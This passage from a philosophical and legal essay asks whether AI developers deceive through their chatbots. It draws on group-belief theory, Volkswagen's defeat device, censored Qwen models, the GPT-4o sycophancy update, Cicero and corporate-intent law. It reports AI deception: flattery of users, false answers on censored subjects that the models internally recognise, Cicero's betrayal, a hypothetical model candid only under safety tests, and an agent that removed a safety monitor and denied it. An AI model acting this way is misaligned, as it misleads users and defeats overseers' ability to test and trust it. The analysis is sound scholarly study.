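If a laboratory can have beliefs and intentions, it should be able to lie. Hormio quotes Lackey's definition, on which a group lies to someone if it states something to them that it believes is false and intends to be deceptive about it in doing so. For Lackey, being deceptive includes concealing information as well as trying to create a false belief.

This definition requires an account of group belief. Lackey holds that a group believes something if a significant percentage of its operative members believe it and their reasons, taken together, are not incoherent. Operative members are those with the authority to decide on the matter, such as a company's directors.

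In *Group belief* (Oxford University Press), Lackey argues against the joint-acceptance account, which builds on Gilbert's work and holds that a group believes whatever its members openly and jointly accept. The argument uses a slightly fictionalised version of a real case. The directors of the tobacco company Philip Morris all believe the evidence that smoking is addictive and linked to lung cancer. Because of the money at stake, they jointly accept as the company's official position that smoking is neither addictive nor harmful, and they advertise it. Lackey takes the case to refute the joint-acceptance account, because on that account the company would believe its own advertisements and so would not be lying.

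Schwengerer (2022), in *Defending Joint Acceptance Accounts of Group Belief*, accepts that on that account the company is not lying, and argues that we instead blame it for intentionally making an epistemic mistake. If the scientific evidence is part of the company's own evidence, the company has failed to adjust its belief to that evidence. If only the directors have the evidence, because they jointly accepted that the studies were unreliable, the company lacks evidence it ought to have.

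The reply has the odd consequence that the joint-acceptance account can clear the company of deception but not its directors. We have defined deception so that the deceiver does not hold the false belief, so if Philip Morris believes its advertisements, it does not deceive its customers either. The directors still do, because each of them wants customers to believe something that no director believes.

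A weakness of Lackey's own account is that it requires members' reasons to fit together. Suppose half the scientists in a field accept a theory because it is simpler than its rival, the other half accept it because it explains more, and each half denies the other's reason. Lackey's account implies that the scientific community does not believe the theory. But *Believing is said of groups in many ways* points out that attributing the belief to the community would explain why it teaches the theory and hires people who understand it. The post concludes that we need several accounts of group belief for different purposes. That seems reasonable, but it is hard to decide whether a company deceived anyone without an account based on what its decision-makers really think.

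On Lackey's account, our company did not lie when its chatbot praised the user's plan. Its directors had no belief about the plan, so the company did not believe that the praise was false. But if the directors knew that the chatbot praised bad plans, and advertised it as always candid so that users would trust it, the advertisement would be a lie.

Hyska describes a spokesperson whose position is in some ways like the chatbot's. At a press conference, a reporter asks her whether her company's slow-release opioid is safe if someone crushes the pill. She has the authority to answer but doesn't know, so she gives her best guess, that it is safe. The directors have seen confidential tests showing that it is not. On Lackey's account, the company has unknowingly asserted something it believes to be false. It lied only if it also intended to be deceptive, and on Bratman's and Gilbert's accounts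 of shared intention it did not, because the directors did not know about the statement.

Hyska then supposes that a scheming executive kept the spokesperson uninformed, precisely so that nobody could say the company meant to deceive the public. Bratman's and Gilbert's accounts still give the same answer. A functional account like List and Pettit's might find a deceptive intention in the company, but Hyska argues that Lackey cannot easily adopt one. Lackey lets groups make assertions that few members know about because we can authorise others to speak for us, whereas we cannot authorise them to believe for us. Nor, Hyska adds, can we authorise anyone to intend for us. (Hyska also suggests that a group could lie to itself.)

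The case of the scheming executive is enough for our argument. If a developer deliberately hid the chatbot's flattery from colleagues so that users would keep believing it, that developer would be a deceiver, whether or not the laboratory was too. The chatbot also differs from Hyska's spokesperson, who believed her guess. In our case, the model internally represents the plan as unsound, and the directors have never heard of the plan.

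Marsili (2023), in *Group Assertions and Group Lies*, proposes dropping the intention to deceive from the definition of a group lie. In one example, everyone knows that a company's board ordered a fraud, but the company denies it because a legal loophole protects the directors as long as the company keeps denying it. The company doesn't expect to fool anyone, yet it seems to be lying. For Marsili, a group lies if it commits itself to the truth of a claim by asserting it, and its actual state of mind is closer to the opposite of the one it expresses.

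The definition allows for uncertainty. A government that tells the public a country has weapons of mass destruction, while thinking the country probably has none, is lying even if it has not ruled them out. An oil company that calls its chemicals safe without ever checking is not lying under this definition, and Marsili classifies its statement as bullshit. The definition also covers intentions. Marsili imagines a university faculty that pledges never to take money from a disgraced donor. The faculty is sure the donor will not offer any, but would accept an offer if one came. A laboratory that pledged never to train for flattery, while planning to do so if competitors gained users that way, would likewise be lying about its intentions.

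Marsili's definition makes it easier to say that a laboratory lies, but not that it deceives, because deceiving still requires an intention to create a false belief. A company can also deceive without lying. Marsili imagines a manufacturer that knows the batteries in its e-cigarettes can explode, but truthfully advertises that the smoke is safe so that customers will think the product is safe.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

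Volkswagen is a real case of a company building its deceptive aim into a machine. Between 2008 and 2015, as Marsili recounts, the company developed a "defeat device" to cheat emissions tests. This let it sell cars in the United States that emitted up to 40 times as much pollution as the law allowed. The device was software that recognised when a car was being tested and ran the pollution controls fully only then. Volkswagen denied the fraud when evidence of it emerged. Lackey quotes the company's claim that the culprits were "a couple of software engineers", which Hyska also mentions.

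The false impression that the cars were clean was part of Volkswagen's plan rather than a side effect, because the plan would have failed if regulators had seen through the test results. We cannot identify this aim by asking whether Volkswagen would have restored the pollution if its cars had turned out to be clean on the road, since it would presumably have been delighted. The programmers did not need to know which car an inspector would test, because the software would mislead any inspector who relied on the test.

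If a few Volkswagen engineers really acted alone, then on Bratman's account the deceptive intention was theirs and not one that the whole company shared. On a functional account, the question is how far the company's other decisions, such as which engines to build and what to tell regulators, depended on the device. Either way, someone had to write software that behaved differently during a test, and it is hard to see how they could have done so without knowing its purpose. So although Volkswagen is a clear case of a company with a deceptive aim, it is not a clear case of a company with an aim that no employee had.

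Developers of reward-trained models choose a reward rather than write out what the model will do, so nobody has to write an instruction to praise bad plans. An investigator who reads the software for Volkswagen's defeat device can see a special routine for tests and infer why it is there, but would find in our reward formula two weights that any of our five designers might have chosen.

A laboratory could build a closer counterpart to the defeat device by training a model to be candid when a question looked like part of a known safety test and to flatter the user otherwise. No code would need to mention flattery, but someone would have to make the reward differ between tests and ordinary use. That choice would be evidence of an intention to mislead the testers. If the model picked up the same habit by accident, it would behave like a Volkswagen with a defeat device, but no one at the laboratory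 would have designed it to do so.

### Companies and models as artificial agents

List suggests that we can think of group agents as a special kind of AI system that runs on people and procedures instead of electronics. On this view, agency can run on biological hardware in humans and other animals, electronic hardware in robots, and social hardware in companies and states. Companies and AI systems both take in information from different sources, combine it, and act on the result.

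Attributing the deception to the laboratory as a group agent makes it harder to defend premise 2, which denies that the model has an intention to mislead. If we credit the laboratory with intentions because it has states that represent the world, states that represent goals, and a capacity to act on them, we have to ask whether the model meets the same conditions. The model already represents the user's plan as unsound. If its training has also given it something that works like a goal of pleasing users, it may be an agent by the standard we applied to the laboratory. It would not follow that the model aims to mislead, any more than it does for the laboratory, but we could no longer defend premise 2 by saying that software is the wrong kind of thing to have intentions.

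One answer is that companies contain people and models do not. List accepts that the two differ, since a group's attitudes depend on those of the members who make it up, whereas an AI system's designers only help cause its behaviour. Someone who thinks that all intentions must ultimately come from minds could therefore accept that companies have intentions and deny that models do. This argument works well for Volkswagen, where some of the people involved had the deceptive aim themselves. It works less well for our three managers, because the company's plan to reassure users falsely would have to come from three people who all rejected it.

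List compares the designers of autonomous systems to parents, who help to make their children who they are but aren't normally held responsible for what those children do as adults. In his view, designing an autonomous system does not automatically make someone responsible for its conduct. If he is right, a laboratory that counts as an agent is not responsible for a model's false answer just because it created the model. It would need a closer connection to the answer.

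We could avoid the problem by treating group intentions as only a way of speaking. Ludwig takes this view of group agents, and Moen's fictionalism points in a similar direction. We could then keep premise 2 without a double standard, since neither the company nor the model would have intentions of its own. But every claim about what a laboratory intended would have to be a claim about people. For Volkswagen, we can name the kind of people we mean, even if we don't know how many there were. But none of the rater, the designer, the tester and the executive intended the misrepresentation. They would be like the people who took the wrong plans out of the drawer, except that together they built a chatbot that misleads its users.

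## Two documented cases: political censorship and the GPT-4o flattery update

We could stipulate what the designer and the executive wanted in our example, but we have to infer what real companies wanted from incomplete records. Two cases have left enough evidence to try the counterfactual test, in which we ask whether the developers would have changed the training to restore a falsehood that had disappeared. Several Chinese models give false answers on subjects that the Chinese government censors, and in April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users.

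### False answers on censored subjects

Some developers publish their models' parameters, so anyone can run the models and examine their internal states. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied such models from Chinese companies, mainly two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. When they asked the larger one, Qwen3-32B, how policies in Xinjiang had affected Uyghur culture, it answered that the Chinese government had always been committed to protecting that culture. The model usually gives false answers about the Uyghurs but occasionally gives a true one.

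To build a test, the researchers had another model write 960 questions, 80 on each of 12 subjects, including Tiananmen, Falun Gong and Taiwan. Qwen3-32B answered each question five times, and a second model scored the answers from 0 (false) to 100 (correct), with 50 for a refusal. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, using 10 to tune their methods and 90 for testing. For the correct answers, they used GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model that answers such questions accurately. They collected 20 of its answers to each question, extracted the factual claims, and kept those that appeared at least three times and passed a check by a different model. This gave them more than 1,500 facts.

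Qwen3-32B contradicted at least one of these facts in 36.6% of its responses to the test questions and refused to answer in 6.4%. The smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking contradicted at least one fact in 45.4% of its responses and refused in 17.6%.

These figures do not measure how often the models give false answers about China in general, because the researchers chose questions that Qwen3-32B tended to get wrong. Since a refusal scored 50, they also favoured questions that produced false answers over those that produced refusals. Casademunt and colleagues point out that they could easily have picked questions that the models always refuse.

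Choosing the worst answers also risks picking questions where the model just doesn't know the facts. To find out what the models knew, the researchers tried several ways of drawing out more truthful answers, including different styles of prompting and extra training on honesty, though none removed all the false answers. In one test, they pooled ten answers to each question and counted a fact as revealed if the answers stated it more often than they contradicted it. The smaller Qwen model revealed 26% of the facts before the extra training and 73% afterwards. The training examples had nothing to do with the censored subjects, so the model must already have had the information.

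The models can also recognise many of their own falsehoods. The researchers showed Qwen3-32B its own answers, presented as another model's, and asked whether they were accurate. It flagged 81% of the untruthful answers and wrongly flagged 8% of the truthful ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on truthful and untruthful answers, was 86.3%, compared with 91.8% for GPT-4.1 mini. The smaller Qwen model scored 83.2%, compared with 96.3% for GPT-4.1 mini. The researchers left out answers on which their measures of honesty disagreed, which made the task somewhat easier than judging every answer.

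The result depended heavily on how they asked. When they asked the smaller model directly whether its last answer contained inaccuracies, its score fell to 34.4%, worse than guessing. It admitted to inaccuracies more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

Like the multiple-choice replies in the shop simulation, these verdicts are only indirect evidence. The researchers also trained probes, which scored 71.3% on the larger model and 82.7% on the smaller one. They take this as further evidence that the models represent the truth about censored subjects. But each training pair contained the same sentence twice, once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to be inaccurate. A probe trained on such pairs may detect whether a situation calls for falsehood rather than whether a sentence is false. The facts that emerged after the honesty training are better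 evidence, and together with the models' verdicts they make it likely that many of the false answers are misrepresentations.

### Does the company or the state want the falsehoods?

Casademunt and colleagues describe the models as trained to censor, but they infer this from the models' behaviour. Their experiments cannot show what anyone at Alibaba wanted.

Other studies suggest the pattern is political. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) used 50 claims that are critical of China but factually grounded, such as that the Chinese military violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. A model that blocks these claims but handles other political topics normally is filtering for sensitivity rather than falsehood. Ten of the nineteen models treated the claims much like other political content, but censorship explained part of the low scores of two Chinese laboratories. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*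 (2026), models deflected political requests, for instance by directing the user to official channels, 23% of the time in Chinese but only 2% in English. We would expect this gap if the developers were mainly concerned about users in mainland China.

Some of the censorship is a by-product. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) found that three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the Chinese company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Presumably nobody at DeepSeek or in the government wanted to stop investors from reading Moutai's accounts.

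Chinese law gives companies a motive. Article 4 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires providers to adhere to "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites people to subvert state power. A technical standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, covers both training text and the models themselves. According to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), companies apply the legal restrictions both in training and through filters on their online services. Such filters cannot explain the Qwen results, because the researchers ran the two models themselves.

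But the rules do not plainly require companies to make their models state falsehoods. According to the summary in Azizi Search's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, Article 4 also calls for providers to improve accuracy and prohibits some kinds of false information. A model that declined to discuss Tiananmen would avoid forbidden content without stating anything untrue. The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism* reports that the final rules, unlike the draft, call for effective measures rather than success in every case. The Measures also exempt organisations that do not offer a service to the mainland public, so they give a company no reason to mislead a researcher in Warsaw who downloads its model.

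Suppose the next Qwen model answered questions about Tiananmen truthfully. The counterfactual test keeps Alibaba's circumstances the same, including the law, so Alibaba would very probably change the model before offering it to the Chinese public. But it might make the model refuse such questions instead of answering them falsely. If either change would satisfy the company, it aims to keep certain content out of the answers, and the falsehoods are a side effect of how it did so. If it trained the model to give the official account as the correct answer, it chose the falsehoods themselves. We could learn which it did from the instructions Alibaba gave to the people who wrote or rated training examples.

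Even if Alibaba chose the falsehoods, it may not have intended to deceive anyone. It may have wanted only to satisfy a regulator, which would require the model to give acceptable answers but wouldn't require users to believe them. Alibaba would then be like the company in Marsili's example, which lies by denying a fraud everyone knows about but isn't trying to create a false belief.

The government is a more plausible intender, because an official history is much more useful to a government if people believe it. Officials intend to deceive if they want the public to believe an account that they themselves reject. If Alibaba's staff knew that officials had this intention and trained the model accordingly, they would be knowingly helping those officials deceive, whatever their own reasons, and would not be innocent agents like the nurse with the laudanum. But officials or employees who believe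 the official account are not deceivers, just as the umpire who misjudged the ball was not. We don't know how many of them believe it, and the number probably varies by subject.

The Chinese state could also cause some false answers without asking any company for them. Its censors remove unwelcome accounts of events from websites, and developers collect training text from the web. A model could learn the official version in pretraining because most of the remaining pages contain it. Nobody at Alibaba would then have decided that the model should repeat that version, and the censors might have been thinking only of human readers. But their intention to mislead those readers would still help explain why the model misleads its users.

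### The GPT-4o update

We know much more about the training of the flattering version of ChatGPT and the decision to release it. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The *New York Times* investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when one user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT said the idea had potential. Willison (2025) cites a Reddit user who said ChatGPT had called a plan to sell "shit on a stick" genius and recommended spending $30,000 on it. These users don't seem to have been fooled, but people with serious plans were using the same model.

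OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong in training. The company combines several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the model's memory of past conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

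We can reproduce this effect with our reward formula, *a* × truth + *b* × approval. Our five designers made flattery score higher by lowering *a*, but adding a signal for users' approval is more like raising *b*. With both weights at 1, the true answer about our user's bad plan scores 1.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If *b* rises to 3, the true answer scores 1 + 1.2 = 2.2 and the flattering one 2.7, although the weight on truth is still 1. OpenAI's real rewards are more complicated, and its account does not include the weights.

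Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the new model generally looked good. People also seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give a new version to a small number of users and compare their reactions. But some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. The company decided to trust the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

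By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

### What the company knew before the launch

The people who approved the update resemble the executive in our example, who saw happy users and had no results on business advice. But OpenAI's testers had given a warning, and our judgment of the decision should depend partly on what it was about. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

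Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describe a more specific warning. The company had narrowed many candidate versions to a handful, and employees called the favourite HH. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. But according to a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, the team thought HH felt off and was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. OpenAI released HH even though the team, according to three employees, had created a Slack channel to discuss this problem of sycophancy.

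The two accounts are compatible if the team discussed sycophancy but did not use the word in their formal assessment. The people who made the decision might then have been like the oblivious designer, who never thinks about flattery. If they knew about the discussion on Slack, they were closer to the gambling designer, who suspects that flattery might win but doesn't check. The *Times* report does not establish who had read the channel. Testing for sycophancy would not have been difficult, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022.

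Neither account suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted users to believe falsehoods about themselves or their plans. The company's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode* quotes OpenAI's aim for a model to behave like a "firm sounding board" and not like "a sponge that doles out praise". OpenAI adopted this wording in February 2025, two months before the update.

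### Would OpenAI have restored the flattery?

OpenAI withdrew HH within days, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem that the company would not have restored the flattery. Users were already ridiculing ChatGPT in public, and a company that had set out to flatter people would also withdraw a model if they noticed the flattery and hated it.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI replaced HH with an earlier version from late March, known as GG, which was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. A version older than GG would have been less sycophantic, but GG was better at mathematics, science and coding, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains. This is very close to the position of the knowing designer, who lowered the weight on truth to get better answers about the news and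 accepted flattery as a side effect. OpenAI may have been reckless or merely careless about HH in April, but it knew about the flattery in GG when it restored that version.

To apply the test to GG, we can suppose that it had stopped flattering users but stayed as good at mathematics. If OpenAI kept GG only for its technical abilities, OpenAI would have been pleased. Its next major model, GPT-5, released that August, suggests that it would have been, because GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking.

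Other evidence is less favourable to OpenAI. By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure of success at the company. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Altman had also decided that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. None of this shows that OpenAI wanted false praise back, because a chatbot can be friendly while giving bad news. But the company had a lasting reason to want users to return, and false praise is one way to bring them back.

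OpenAI's spokesperson told the *Times* that the company pays attention to whether users return because it sees return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. If the people who chose HH believed this, they were like engineers who have not noticed that their coin detector accepts slugs. If they chose HH because they realised that users were returning for the flattery, then flattery was part of its function. But they would count as deceivers only if they also wanted users to believe praise that they themselves did not believe. Messages from the days before the launch might show what they thought, but neither OpenAI's account nor the *Times* report quotes any that settle the question.

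We also don't know whether GPT-4o's praise was a misrepresentation. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI called the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous", which suggests that the model represented one thing and said another. But OpenAI offered no measurements of the model's internal states, and "disingenuous" may only describe how the answers sounded. The training could instead have made the model's own assessments more generous, in which case it represented the soggy cereal cafe as a fairly promising business. This is plausible because false conclusions scored higher on a truth probe after training in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments. We have good evidence about what GPT-4o's trainers wanted but little about what the model represented, whereas the reverse is true for Qwen.

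### Cicero

Meta's Cicero is a simpler case because its makers said they wanted honesty and took steps to get it. Meta announced Cicero in 2022. It plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in private and then all move at once. Human players often betray each other. To make Cicero largely honest and helpful to the people it talked to, Meta's researchers trained it on a "truthful" selection of messages from human games and made it write messages that fitted the moves it was planning.

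Cicero deceived people anyway. In *AI Deception* (2024), Peter Park and colleagues describe a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to trick England. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea, where the attack was planned. Other broken promises might have reflected a change of plan, but Cicero arranged this attack before making the promise.

The researchers would surely have been delighted by a later version that kept its promises and still won, so the false promises fail the counterfactual test. The false promises also go against what the researchers did in training, not only what they announced. Cicero most likely made them because the researchers also wanted it to win, and betrayal helps people win at Diplomacy. The researchers could have foreseen some deception from a program that plays such a game well. But Meta did not intend England's player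 to have a false belief, whether or not anyone else did.

### Published principles as evidence of aims

Meta stated its aim for a single program, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic now publish long documents about how their models in general should behave. OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026, and its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls the Spec a "public description of how we want our models to behave". One of the Spec's five main values is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Users can ask the model to argue for a particular view, but it should not adopt one merely because it thinks they want to hear it. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) quotes a passage that criticises models that optimise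 for "immediate approval", which fairly describes HH.

Anthropic's document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), goes further and calls itself "a detailed description of Anthropic's intentions" for the values and behaviour of its model, Claude. In *Claude’s new constitution*, Anthropic says it wants Claude to hold "high standards of honesty". These standards rule out even white lies, such as Nina's praise for her friend's singing. They do not apply to what Anthropic calls performative assertions, which Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, illustrates with someone playing devil's advocate or another character.

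If we took these documents at face value, premise 4 of the argument for the developer as deceiver would fail for both companies, because the developers would have intended true answers. But the answers a company says it wants may not be the ones its training rewards. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec a target, not a claim that the models already behave this way, and admits that training can inadvertently teach them to do otherwise. When the company published the October version, it again said that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that a week earlier OpenAI had reported that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied having done so. Such a false denial could occur whether a company sincerely wanted honesty and had not achieved it or had never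 tried very hard.

It is also unclear whose intentions a document records. OpenAI says that dozens of people have contributed text to the Spec and that a broad group from across the company approves the final version. Under Peter French's account of corporate intention, this procedure could make the Spec's aims OpenAI's own. Under Bratman's account, the aims belong to the people who share them, who may not include the people who set the reward weights or decide what to release. In April 2025, the Spec discouraged sycophancy, but the release process did not test for it. OpenAI afterwards wrote that "stating our goals isn't enough on its own" and promised to let problems of this kind block a launch.

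A published principle is therefore better evidence of a company's aims if it affects what the company does. OpenAI says it considers conformity with the Spec when it chooses reward signals, and in March 2026 it released a set of tests that covers as much of the document as possible. If the company delayed a release because a model failed such a test, that would be much better evidence of its aims than a principle for which it has never given anything up.

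Some of the commitments cover the company's own aims as well as the model's answers. OpenAI says it intends to optimise responses for the benefit of users, not for revenue or for time on its site that does not benefit them. If it keeps to this, it cannot be the mercenary designer, who flatters people to stop them cancelling their subscriptions. The commitment still allows a goal of 5% more daily users, provided the extra use is good for them. An investigator would want to know how OpenAI distinguishes beneficial use from other use, because the users who preferred HH also came back more often.

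A company can also change the document to fit the model. OpenAI says that when training produces behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, it treats this as a serious bug and adjusts either the behaviour or the Spec. Changing the Spec can be reasonable, since a rule may turn out to be a bad one. But if the company rewrote a rule after seeing what the model did, the match between rule and behaviour would not show that the company had aimed at that behaviour in training. The dates of the Spec's versions can show whether a rule came first. The rule against sycophancy was two months old when OpenAI released HH, so the company did not invent it afterwards as an excuse.

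## How the law attributes a machine's false statements to a company

We could leave open what OpenAI's staff wanted in April 2025, but courts often have to decide what a company knew or intended, even when it acted through a machine. Sometimes they investigate what particular people had in mind. They can also attribute to a company a state of mind that perhaps nobody in it had, or hold it liable regardless of its state of mind. Only a finding about what people actually wanted would directly support premise 4, that the developers' intentions had the right content.

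### The programmer's knowledge

In April 2017, a trading program owned by the company B2C2 sold the cryptocurrency ether for about 250 times its market price. B2C2's director, Boonen, had designed the program. It normally set its prices from other orders on an exchange run by the company Quoine. If there were too few orders, it used a fallback price of 10 bitcoins for one ether, when the market price was about 0.04. Quoine made a mistake while updating its systems, which stopped its own program from placing orders, so B2C2's program switched to the fallback price. The exchange's software then calculated that two other traders could no longer cover their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. Quoine cancelled the trades and B2C2 sued.

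Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had mistakenly expected to pay something near the market price, and that B2C2 knew this. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over, so the judge at the Singapore International Commercial Court (2019) had to decide whose knowledge counted. The judge chose the programmer's, because the programmer caused the trading software to work as it does. With a kitchen blender, the judge reasoned, it would be the knowledge of the person who puts in the ingredients and switches it on.

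A majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) agreed in *Quoine v B2C2* and refined the test. It asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the offer, and whether the programmer was trying to take advantage of this. Knowing the type of mistake is enough, since programmers "are not expected to be prophets". The majority also counted anything the programmer learned after writing the program but before the contract was made, to cover someone who discovers the mistake and leaves the program running to exploit it.

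B2C2 won on this point. The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the fallback price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and that he thought trades at that price were unlikely. The morning after the trades, Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", but the majority held that this showed only what he realised afterwards. Jonathan Mance, who dissented, would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened, which was obviously that there had been an error. Mance's test is arguably fairer to the buyers, but it replaces Boonen's real state of mind with an imaginary trader's.

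The majority's test allows for general intentions, as we did for developers who never saw our user's plan. By analogy, it would cover a company that discovers its chatbot is praising bad plans and leaves it running to profit from users' mistakes. It probably wouldn't cover developers who merely rewarded approval, because "Your plan is sound" is sometimes true, so they need not have expected that only mistaken people would believe it.

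The reasoning is harder to apply to behaviour a model has learned. Both courts stressed that B2C2's program was deterministic, so it always gave the same output for the same input and did only what its programmer had told it to. The appeal judges could trace the price to Boonen, who had chosen it and could explain why. Nobody at our company chose the words "Your plan is sound". The trial judge expected the law to develop for artificial intelligence that might have "a mind of its own". SCL's *Explainable machine learning* warns that looking to the programmer's knowledge may not be appropriate for decisions made by machine learning.

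But determinism may be the wrong place to draw the line. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* describes deterministic algorithms as giving the same output for the same input and as applying pre-programmed rules to reach preset conclusions. A trained model can give the same output each time without applying such rules. If its developers remove the random element from how it picks words, a chatbot could give our user the same answer every time, even though nobody chose that answer. A court could instead ask why the developers chose the reward. It would then have to examine their reasons as closely as the trial judge examined Boonen's, because any of our five designers could have chosen the same formula.

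### Intention in the system a company adopts

Courts have traditionally looked for a senior person whose state of mind they can treat as the company's. Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, proposes that they look at the company's systems instead. Under this theory, which Bant calls *systems intentionality*, the systems, policies and practices a company actually uses both constitute and reveal its states of mind, even if they differ from its official documents.

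Bant's example is a cook who follows a cake recipe. We can tell that the cook means to bake a cake, even if a food processor does the mixing or a helper follows the steps while hoping the cake will fail. If the cook claims to be making a cake but produces pancakes, Bant would require the cook to prove that this was a mistake. A mistake becomes very hard to believe if the cook keeps making pancakes without changing the method.

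Bant presumes that a company knows the critical features of its systems, and treats default settings and missing steps as evidence of what the company wants. But Bant also distinguishes the intention to use a system, which is always present, from the specific intention to produce a particular result. A court decides whether the company had that specific intention by looking at the system's features.

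Australia's highest court considered the theory in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). A college that offered vocational courses funded through government loans had removed safeguards against enrolling people who were unsuitable or didn't realise they were signing up. The judges unanimously found that the college had acted unconscionably and that its chief executive was liable as an accessory, as the law firm Sparke Helmore explains in *High Court of Australia rules on corporate systems unconscionability*.

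The judges adopted Bant's approach to different degrees. Justice Gordon wrote that corporations "think" and act through systems. Justice Edelman described a company as acting through a system, including an automated one, that people in control of the company had authorised. Bant worries that requiring authorisation would let companies disown practices they had tolerated for years without formally approving. The legal scholar Cheong reports that Justices Steward and Beech-Jones supported Gordon's reasoning, while Bant says only that this is arguable. The case concerned an enrolment process, so it did not decide what a company intends when a trained model misleads someone.

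Bant has since applied the theory to a government. Under Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, an automated system wrongly demanded money from people who had received welfare payments. Ministers and senior officials blamed individual mistakes, ignorance and incompetence. Bant's *Rethinking Public Responsibility* uses a thought experiment to argue that the scheme suggests the organisation as a whole had a culpable state of mind. The theory is attractive in cases like that of our rater, tester and executive, where each person has an innocent explanation.

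With a chatbot, though, it is unclear what corresponds to the recipe. If it is the reward formula, flattery is the result of following the recipe correctly, because training produced what the formula favoured. If it is the company's plan for a good adviser, flattery is a failure to follow the recipe. Bant would look at what the company does after it discovers the flattery. Retraining the model would suggest that the flattery was a mistake, while leaving the model alone for a year would suggest that the company had wanted it all along.

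But a company can keep a fault because removing it would mean losing something else, as when OpenAI restored the sycophantic GG for its technical abilities. A court that followed Bant might infer that OpenAI intended the flattery, but under the counterfactual test the flattery looks more like a side effect. Bant's presumption is useful because the company has the documents it would need to prove a mistake. If it can't prove one, the court may find an intention without proof that anyone aimed at the falsehood.

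### The algorithm as part of the company's mind

Companies now let software decide who gets a loan and which shares to buy. In *The Extended Corporate Mind*, Diamantis points out that the law has long defined corporate misconduct in terms of what employees do. A company could therefore escape liability by handing decisions to algorithms. To prevent this, Diamantis proposes that the law sometimes treat companies as if they "know" information on their servers and "intend" decisions their automated systems reach.

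The proposal draws on the extended mind thesis, which holds that a mind includes anything that sufficiently assists its thinking. In the best-known example, from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address as readily as other people recall it. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto believed the museum was at that address before he looked. Diamantis would similarly extend a company's mind to its algorithms.

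In our business-plan case, this might mean that the company counts as knowing the plan was unsound, because the model internally represents it that way. This could be so even though the company's directors have never heard of the plan. If the company also counted as intending the chatbot's answer, it would begin to look like a liar.

However, Otto's notebook is part of his mind because he relies on it to decide what to do. A bank relies on its loan algorithm similarly. The user relies heavily on the chatbot's verdict on the plan, but our company doesn't use that verdict to decide anything. By that standard, the chatbot's answer is more plausibly part of the user's mind than of the company's.

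Even for the bank, the proposal is of limited help to someone who thinks developers are the deceivers. If the algorithm has an intention that then counts as the company's, premise 2 is false, because the machine had an intention. If the algorithm has none, the law is creating an intention for the company. Diamantis's phrase "as if" allows this second reading. Creating an intention this way may be good policy, but it cannot establish what anyone at the company wanted.

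### Intent as a legal status

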